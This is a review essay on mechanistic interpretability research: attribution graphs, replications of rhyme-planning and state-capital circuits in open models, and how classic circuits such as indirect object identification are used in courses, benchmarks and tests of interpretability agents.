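Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say a precise figure is hard to give. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers call the cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows that a mechanism operates in a certain context, but not that the mechanism is typical.

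The most serious gap in the graphs is that they take attention patterns as given, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with an induction problem, in which "Aunt Sally" appears early in the text and the model must complete a later "Aunt". The graph for Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

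Missing features cause other failures. On a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the answer back to the words. Features that matter because they are inactive are also easy to miss, unless researchers already have a second prompt for comparison, as they did with Jordan and Batkin.

Each graph also applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to calculate connections that would hold for every prompt, but many large connections linked features that were never active together. For addition, they avoided much of this problem by including only features active on sums, and the connections were mostly easy to interpret. Outside addition, they found the general connections hard to understand.

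### A different standard of evidence

Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's choice of names with 26 attention heads, which they labeled using separate experiments. The Claude graphs use features as nodes, as in the work on curve detectors, so a researcher can see that a path runs through a feature for Texas. They also include the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running but did not explain. But the graphs don't show why heads attend to one name and not another, a question that took up much of the 2022 study.

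Averages can hide large errors on individual sentences or combine two mechanisms into one circuit, and studying one prompt at a time avoids this. Exploration is also fast. Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours, although follow-up tests take longer. But a study of one prompt can't establish how often a mechanism operates. The test on 25 poems is one of the few times they measured an intervention on a random sample, and even there they measured the effect of injected words.

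The 2022 criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality have no direct counterpart here. Before pruning, the local replacement model is automatically faithful in the sense that its error terms make it reproduce the original output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues report a "completeness score", but it measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features instead of error terms, not whether the graph and the model still agree after researchers remove the same parts from both. They also chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

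Most of the evidence comes from interventions instead. Swapping Texas for the Byzantine Empire is a more specific test than any average score, because the model should then give a particular new answer. It is also more selective, since the researchers decide which groups of features to change and how strongly. Wang and colleagues found the worst failures of their own circuit by using a program to search for them, and neither Claude paper describes such a search. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since published replications and extensions of the method.

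## 2025–2026: attempts to repeat and extend the Claude studies

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the company has released neither the model's weights nor its transcoder, but other researchers can apply the method to open models. Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs on popular open models. The website Neuronpedia displays the graphs. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, which also involved Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, followed in August 2025. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) announced the review, along with open transcoders and a way to run interventions on Neuronpedia.

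Rhyme planning became the main test because the original claim was unusually specific. Haiku appeared to choose a rhyming word at the line break, then write the next line to lead to that word.

### Two conditions for planning

A model may hold information about a later word without planning for it. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a classifier trained on its activations could predict many tokens ahead, but the task needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions, both causal:

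- Forward planning: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin. It would write "is" next whether or not it did, so this would count only as forward planning.

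Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the answer is "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a". The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had written the article. Suppressing such features made models that had succeeded do worse on "an". Multiplying them by five made models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, choose "an" far more often.

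An "accountant" feature could also raise the logit of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. The researchers checked this by strengthening the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features that promote the article.

Couplets gave a different result. The researchers collected 985 opening lines and asked each model for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its graphs showed little planning. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line, where it got the rhyming sound before picking a word.

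Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by replacing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line with those for another sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which satisfies the forward condition. If the models had also written towards the new rhyme, the altered second line should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original second line did. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and steered the model towards the new sound each time. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the altered line had not made it easier to reach. Their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which weakens this negative result.

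The larger models did show some short-range planning. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active a few tokens early, in time for the model to write "in the night". Both kinds of planning improved with model size, but forward planning improved sooner.

### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a method that takes much less compute. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. This needs no transcoder, so they could test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

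Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Much of this effect passed through two attention heads. In four couplets, replacing only those heads' outputs with their steered values recovered 59–93% of the change in the model's preferred continuation.

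An effect from changing the representation of the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning. That word sets the rhyme, so the change is much like changing the prompt, and a model without any plan could still attend to the word when it reaches the end of the next line. Maar and colleagues got better evidence from a regeneration test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing last word. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had led up to it.

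The regeneration test can also pick up shared subject matter. Opening lines that end in "night" tend to be about darkness and light, so the next line may end in a word like "bright" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the other rhymes appeared, which does not rule this out. Hanna and Ameisen instead compared two lines written for the same opening. This difference in method may explain why Maar and colleagues found backward planning in all 23 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little in couplets.

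*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) tested separately what a model stores and what it uses. Ma and Rui first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a single token's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the classifiers predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first token of the new line. Ma and Rui then patched activations between opening lines whose last words had similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other opening line when one token was patched at every layer.

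| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

All these models store information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B seems to use it. In that model, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but largely stops doing so around layer 30 of 62, where patching the line break begins to change it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for patching the whole residual stream at the best layer. These rates come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

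The result for Gemma 3 27B is the closest match to Haiku so far. It shows that the line break carries the required sound, but it doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word, which the "rabbit" features suggested in Haiku. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while a Llama model almost eight times as large does not respond to patching there, so training or architecture must matter as well as size.

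### A test of the line break in small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried to repeat the experiment that had located Haiku's plan. He tested seven combinations of four models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six open cross-layer transcoders. He split the original result into three claims: that the intervention works at only one token, that this token is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there.

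Jacopin used four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyming word. Intervening at one token at a time, he suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different one. In six of the seven combinations, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh only at the token before that. It had no effect at any line break. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two combinations, where the injected word's probability rose to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B.

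The fact that the injection works at only one position is poor evidence that the model makes a decision there. Most of the random features Jacopin injected also raised the probability of the word they promote most only when injected at the last token. The last token is next to the output, so an injection there affects the next word most directly, whatever the model is doing.

These prompts left the model nothing to plan, since only one word was missing. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the last line break, intervened there and had the models write the whole last line, 8,640 lines in all. With the feature for "around" injected, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with "around", compared with none without the injection. But the effect had faded by the end of the line, where the model rhymed as before, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

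In the last experiment, Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Instead of using features, he copied the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in about 1.4% of lines. Ma and Rui's very similar patch changed 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, so the method can detect an effect where one exists.

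Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition on the original finding, not a refutation. He estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The largest open transcoder he used had 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku's. Lindsey and colleagues found features by tracing back from a completed line to those that had led to it. Jacopin had no tool for making graphs with these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output promotes a rhyming word. Such a search favours features that produce a word immediately and could miss those that represent a plan. At the one token where the intervention worked, the features he suppressed were inactive, so he was adding a new signal rather than removing an existing plan.

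The residual-stream patch addresses the objection about features, because it would transfer a plan in any form. The objection about size remains, and Jacopin could run the patch on only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed in the verse form the experiment required.

### Swapping every state capital

The Dallas example has been easier to repeat. Lindsey and colleagues had replaced Haiku's Texas features with those for five other places. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) made such replacements for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 American states, using Gemma 2 2B and an open transcoder. A program grouped the features by how they responded to related prompts. To replace one state with another, they suppressed the first state's groups and strengthened the second's.

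The model named the new state's capital for 72.8% of pairs. Random features from the same layers succeeded for 0.7%, and features chosen only for their influence in the graph succeeded for 4.2%. These controls show that the groups contain the right features. The test is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair and kept the best, so some successes may have come from injecting the new capital directly. The same procedure worked for 77.8% of swaps involving book characters and their authors, but only 18.9% of those involving paintings and their painters' first names.

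### The Dallas circuit in plain neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and leave errors that nobody can interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested whether the model's own MLP neurons could be used instead. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using each neuron's activation before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form after a singular or plural subject.

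The researchers then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of that model. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals, as it had in Haiku. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

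The same steps appear in another company's model with a different unit of analysis, which is striking. The steering tests are better evidence than the match between the diagrams, because the researchers sorted the neurons already knowing which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and the diagram leaves out more than 90% of the neurons they traced.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much such tests establish, starting from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King's hero, but answered "Simba", the hero's name, after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. In November 2026, Yavuz reported testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on similar questions in smaller models.

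One experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was the capital of a country. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had no effect. The neurons supplied nearly the same signal whatever the country, and the model relied on that signal.

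For the two-step questions, Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step, such as the name of the hero. This changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma 3 1B. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough for the Lion King question. Among the questions where copying all 12 neurons worked, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

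Separate sets of neurons can exist without separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons will reverse the answer, so two sets that don't overlap can each do it. If the lead is 5, it takes 11 neurons, so any two sets must overlap. The actual neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate sets were found for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4, compared with 4 of 13 with a larger lead.

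The groups still worked when Yavuz rephrased a question, but had little effect on other questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the typical group lowered the lead by 152% on its own question and by 18% on others. One would expect this from neurons that carry particular content such as "Simba". The "say a capital" neuron in Llama can transfer because it performs a step that many questions share. Even on their own questions, the 12 neurons did not carry only the intermediate answer, because values copied from an unrelated two-step question also caused much of the drop.

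### Why a head attends where it does

The original graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of features to explain where a head attends, and added the results to the graphs.

This is possible because a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features with strengths aₚ and directions dₚ, and the stream at an earlier position is a sum with strengths b_q and directions d_q, then

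xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = Σₚ Σ_q aₚ b_q (dₚᵀ W_QK d_q)

plus terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each term belongs to one pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, suppose a feature for "the current word is Aunt" has strength 2, a feature at "Sally" for "the previous word was Aunt" has strength 3, and their directions give 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A large term of this kind would reveal the induction step that the original graph left out. Researchers still have to compare positions, because softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally.

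The OpenMOSS group replaced attention with sparse, readable units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. Neuronpedia now displays the Dallas graph with these units and can make similar graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presents Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads one at a time. Most open graphs still treat attention as fixed, and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the limitations of its library.

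### Counting characters along a curve

In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, infer the usual line length from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it must add up the tokens' lengths.

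Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would be simpler but make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would take up far too many dimensions. Individual transcoder features each respond to a stretch of the curve, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 each respond to a range of angles.

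The shape also makes comparison easy. In a simplified version with a single circle, a count of n characters sits at the angle wn and a line width of L at the angle wL. An attention head can rotate the first point by k characters before comparing the two, which gives

cos(w(n + k − L))

If a head rotates by k characters, the match between the character count and the line width is closest when exactly k characters remain. For example, if each character corresponds to 3 degrees, the width is 80 and the head rotates by five characters, the match is perfect at a count of 75. At a count of 60, which is 15 characters away, the match falls to cos 45°, or about 0.71. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way with different offsets and together estimate the space left. Later layers combine that estimate with the length of the next word to determine whether to start a new line.

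An attribution graph of this behaviour contains many features that each cover a few counts. The geometric description replaces them with one curve and a rotation. An accurate graph can therefore make a simple computation look complicated.

### Tracing other kinds of model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which reads images as well as text, and relies on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extend the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from noise in several steps. They describe their search in much more detail than the Claude papers did. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and made about 150 graphs, then kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test succeeded. In ten of the experiments, annotators judged pairs of images without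 knowing which one the researchers had altered. Interventions guided by the graphs achieved effects that changing one feature could not. But each graph explains a single feature at a single step, so none explains how the model generates a whole image.

### What outsiders can check

Draye and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not released its system for training cross-layer transcoders. They used their open substitute to train one for Llama 3.2 1B, with about a million features, in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Outsiders can therefore test whether the method works and whether other models use similar mechanisms, but not whether the published graphs describe Haiku correctly. Maar and colleagues say that the rhyme findings "cannot be independently reproduced".

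The rhyme experiment would be hard to copy exactly even on an open model. Jacopin notes that the description of the test that located the plan omits the steering strength and the baseline probability. In his own experiments, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one model, injecting a different feature changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. The size of the effect also depended more on the transcoder than on the model. If a replication with an open transcoder fails, the cause could be the model, the transcoder, or the choice of feature or steering strength.

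Methods that don't use transcoders remove some of this uncertainty. Anthropic could patch Haiku's whole residual stream at the line break and publish how many rhymes changed. Outsiders still could not repeat the experiment, but they could compare its result directly with the 67% for Gemma 3 27B and the near-zero rates for other open models.

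## 2021–2026: how the examples entered courses, tools and benchmarks

Open transcoders and libraries such as circuit-tracer let a student build an attribution graph in a day or two. Most students still meet induction heads or the indirect object identification circuit first, partly because researchers turned the papers on them into videos, notebooks and exercises soon after publication.

### From papers to notebooks

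In late 2022, Nanda recorded a video walkthrough of "Interpretability in the Wild" with three of its authors. He had already covered "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", and he next covered the induction-heads paper, which he had helped write at Anthropic. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he encouraged other researchers to make such videos, because he thought they were far more useful than papers for the effort they took.

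Viewers could try the experiments themselves, because Wang and colleagues had released their code and Nanda had written a library, now called TransformerLens, for reading and changing a model's internal values. Its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses the name-picking task to show how a researcher explores an unfamiliar behaviour. It runs GPT-2 small on eight sentences and works back from the output to the heads that matter. The average logit difference is 3.55, almost the same as over the original 100,000 sentences, though individual sentences range from 1.72 to 5.77. Nanda says in the notebook that he is skimping on rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly.

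Callum McDougall started from this notebook when he wrote the indirect object identification exercises for ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a free online curriculum and four-to-five-week bootcamp. In *Circuit Discovery*, a chapter for a course by David Bau's research group, Yao and Prakash (2024) credit the notebook as the inspiration for their own.

### Why the task suits a classroom

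GPT-2 small is publicly available and small enough to run in a free online notebook. Kaieda (2026) reports in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* that ARENA's interpretability chapter ran on an ordinary Mac, and suggests that learners whose computers have little memory choose the parts that use GPT-2 over those that use Gemma.

The sentences are also easy to work with. Each name is a single token, so a student can read the model's choice from the logits at one position. If all the sentences have the same number of tokens, the second "John" can always be in the same place, and the student can average or swap activations without aligning the sentences first. According to TransformerLens, its code breaks if the lengths differ.

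The demonstration uses each sentence twice, with a different name as the right answer each time, to cancel any general bias toward one name. For example, GPT-2 small's final normalisation step adds 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary". If the circuit contributes 3.5, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4.5 when John is right and by 2.5 when Mary is right, which averages to 3.5.

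Induction heads are just as convenient, because a program can generate the test text from random tokens and a two-layer model is enough. The curve detector work is harder to turn into an exercise, because it took months and much of the evidence consists of pictures that a person has to judge, so students can't use a single number to check whether the experiment worked.

### What gets lost in teaching

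Bau's group gave induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit a chapter each in October 2024. Demidov and Goswami wrote the first, *Induction* (2024). It explains the token-loss difference and the phase change, and Demidov objects that the token-loss score gives little information about particular in-context tasks. Later experiments supported this objection. In the chapter's intuitive explanation, the previous-token head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token, but in the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found, the induction head does this.

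Yao and Prakash define faithfulness, completeness and minimality and report that the indirect object identification circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. They explain that Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample of subsets, but omit that the circuit failed the hardest of these tests. A student could therefore assume that the circuit met all three criteria.

*Week 8*, a tutorial from a spring 2026 course at Northeastern University, uses the indirect object identification circuit to illustrate K-composition. It says that earlier heads change the keys so that the name movers attend to the right name. But Wang and colleagues found the important effect in the name movers' queries, which makes it Q-composition. Yao and Prakash described this correctly in 2024.

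The 2026 tutorial includes warnings from later research that one head may take part in several circuits, that a circuit may not work on other prompts, and that backup components can hide a head's importance. In class, students look for the heads that help a model recognise puns, then discuss how their result compares with "more localized circuits like IOI" (indirect object identification). They are using the 2022 IOI circuit as a standard for judging a new solution, which is how Kuhn said scientists use exemplars.

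### The published circuit as an answer key

Researchers who automate the search for circuits need a way to check whether a program has found the right one. The true circuit is known in a model compiled from a written program, but such models differ from trained ones. Researchers had already described the indirect object identification circuit in detail in a real language model, so it became a test for new methods.

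"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery" introduced one of the first, ACDC, in 2023. Its lead author, Arthur Conmy, had also worked on the 2022 circuit. Northeastern University outlines the procedure:

1. Start with every connection in the model.
2. Patch one connection and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the connection if the change is below a chosen threshold.
4. Repeat for the other connections, and keep whatever remains.

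Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their automated method for finding circuits, by treating circuits from earlier studies as correct answers. They measured how much of each published circuit ACDC kept and how much it kept from the rest of the model. By this standard, a perfect method keeps the whole published circuit and nothing else.

The published circuit is incomplete, so this standard can penalise a method for finding real parts of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues added 63 head-position pairs to the original 26, and the larger circuit better accounted for the model's mistakes. Suppose all 89 belong to the mechanism and a program finds exactly those. It would score only 29%, because only 26 of its 89 choices are in the 2022 circuit. A program that returned only the original 26 would score 100%, although it would miss most of the mechanism.

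Recovering the published heads is still useful evidence that a method works. A method that misses the name movers has probably failed, because several independent experiments support their role. The evidence is weaker for borderline heads, some of which Wang and colleagues included because they passed an arbitrary cut-off. Two methods that use the same sentences, metric and kind of ablation may also agree because they miss the same things.

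Scoring circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour avoids the need for a list of correct heads. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) has a public leaderboard for circuit-finding methods and includes indirect object identification for several models, among them GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that traces whole paths through a model. The method either removes a path's effect or replaces it with the effect from an altered prompt. As the entrants expected, replacement did better on GPT-2 small, because the benchmark's measure also uses altered prompts. On Qwen2.5 the choice made no significant difference. A method can therefore score higher by using the same kind of ablation as the benchmark. The entrants also used an older check and reported that their method recovered the known circuit.

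Researchers still use the indirect object identification task in 2026, sometimes on models other than GPT-2. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trains small models on the task alone. A model with two layers and one head per layer does about as well as one with more heads. Such a small model is a cleaner test case than GPT-2 small, but because it learned only to pick names, it may do the task differently from a model trained to predict all kinds of text.

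### An agent that may already know the answer

Unlike a program that looks for circuits by patching connections, a language model has probably been trained on the 2022 paper. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested how this affects AI agents that do interpretability research. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a known circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, convert internal states to token probabilities and write new prompts. After each round of experiments, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose what to test next. Claude then grouped the components by function.

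Haklay and colleagues used six published circuits as reference answers. Two were for indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and tracking what is in a box. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they used 18 heads in six classes, leaving out the original circuit's eight backup name movers. GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched best.

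The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but it scored about the same as a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component. The score covers only the final answer, so it does not reflect the agent's attempts to test its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the name-picking circuit, without giving it any experimental results, and it listed the heads by layer and number. In the part of the answer they print, Claude correctly names all 16 heads in five of the classes but wrongly lists two heads as duplicate token heads. Head 2.2 is a previous token head, and head 1.4 is not in the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit.

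This would have been easy to miss because Claude never said that it recognised the task while analysing the heads, and it mostly described them in its own words, though one explanation of head 9.9 used the term "name mover". Its answers were also imperfect, even though it could have recited nearly all of them. For some other circuits, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper but could guess a plausible mechanism from the task. For example, it guessed something close to the published algorithm for tracking objects in boxes.

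To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers corrupted their results. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Performance barely changed up to α = 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had only been reciting, it should have done equally well with pure noise, so the results must have mattered. The stable part of the curve is harder to interpret. If a token has a true probability of 70% and shuffling gives it 1%, the agent sees about 22% at α = 0.7. Another token may look stronger in that one result, but the true one can still stand out over many experiments if the shuffling differs each time. Claude may have recovered the pattern this way, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise hid.

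Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the matrices that control where two heads look, then separately the ones that control what the heads write, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, the silhouette score is

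(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2.

For the name-picking heads in GPT-2 small, the published classes score 0.21 on average, compared with −0.28 for random groups and 0.03 for the agent's groups. The published classes therefore reflect real structure in the weights, though they are not sharply separated. For the colour task, the published classes score only 0.02. The measure evaluates only how heads are grouped, so it can't show whether the descriptions are right. It also can't detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the published classes would score 0.21.

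New problems are a more direct remedy for memorisation. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, inspired by a similar series from ARENA, sets monthly challenges such as working out how a small network counts the distinct symbols in a list. The puzzles are meant for people, but they could also test agents, which could not have memorised the solution to a puzzle released after their training. Success on such small networks would be only limited evidence that an agent could analyse a language model.

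### What courses assign now

The order below comes from Kaieda's list of ARENA's exercises in August 2026 and the spring 2026 schedule of Northeastern University (2026).

| Example | ARENA | Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Set 1.2, after building a transformer | Part of week 8, on copying tokens and concepts |
| Name-picking circuit | Set 1.4.1 | Main case study in week 8 |
| Attribution graphs | Second half of set 1.4.2 | Notebook in week 8 |
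| Modular addition | Set 1.5.2 | Reading on grokking in week 9 |
| Curve detectors | No set | No session |

Induction heads and the name-picking circuit were among the highlights of an earlier edition, ARENA 2.0. McDougall added attribution graphs in early 2026. According to *New ARENA material*, students first write their own code to calculate and prune a graph, then use circuit-tracer to run experiments on it. The only prerequisite is the set on building a transformer, so students can reach these exercises without doing the name-picking ones. The name-picking exercises may also be optional. Kaieda notes that ARENA's code repository marks only the first two sets of the chapter as compulsory, but wasn't sure this was up to date.

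Curve detectors now appear mainly in reading lists. Princeton University's *Systems and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), a core course for neuroscience doctoral students, lists "Zoom In" as optional background for a class on high-level vision. The paper suits that class because Olah and colleagues borrowed several of their seven arguments, including the tests with drawn curves and rotated images, from research on animal vision.

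Nanda, who did much to popularise the older examples, no longer presents them as models for new research. His 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, still recommends ARENA's introductory exercises and says beginners should be able to write activation patching code for a model like GPT-2 small. But he counts the search for circuits of heads and his own work on modular addition among the field's past fads. Once researchers had found the heads responsible for a task, he writes, it was rarely clear what to do next, because single heads do several jobs. None of his suggested first projects repeats any of the three original case studies. In one project, students form a hypothesis from an attribution graph of a small Gemma model and check it by other means, such as changing the prompt.

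These courses now teach attribution graphs alongside induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit. Students still learn activation patching on the older examples, but in his guide Nanda recommends other topics for research projects.

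## Whether the famous cases represent ordinary network computation

Courses, benchmarks and AI agents keep using the same few circuits, so how researchers chose those circuits affects how the field thinks networks work. One well-studied case can prove that a network sometimes works in a certain way, but it can't show how often. If researchers chose their cases because they looked tractable, those cases may be a biased sample of what networks do.

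### How researchers chose their cases

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues wanted to persuade sceptics that at least one kind of meaningful neuron exists, so they chose a kind that was simple and easy to test. Because they chose an easy case, curve detectors are a poor basis for estimating how many of the network's neurons a person could understand.

Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Much of what a language model does has no such algorithm. For example, nobody can write down a three-step procedure for deciding whether the next paragraph should begin with "However". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads through a different kind of selection. They first simplified the model by removing its MLPs, then looked for whatever stood out in the weights.

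*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists choosing a behaviour as the first step of the standard workflow, and explains that a clearly defined behaviour has a circuit that is easier to interpret. Newer papers also report selected cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand in their weight-sparse models, "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

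After choosing a task, researchers also usually keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, and they skip parts of the computation that seem dull. Lindsey and colleagues report that a large fraction of the active features on a prompt are "boring". These features may be more typical of the model's computation than the ones in the published diagrams.

Benchmarks then reuse the selected cases. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate interpretability research, has ten replication tasks, including indirect object identification, induction, copy suppression and modular addition. It also has open-ended questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the general problem "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers deliberately selected simple tasks and had less success with more arbitrary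 circuits.

### Reasons to expect more of the same

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing it with the use of model organisms in biology, where detailed study of a few convenient species leads to discoveries that apply to others. They expected a detailed study of one clear task to reveal phenomena that occur more widely.

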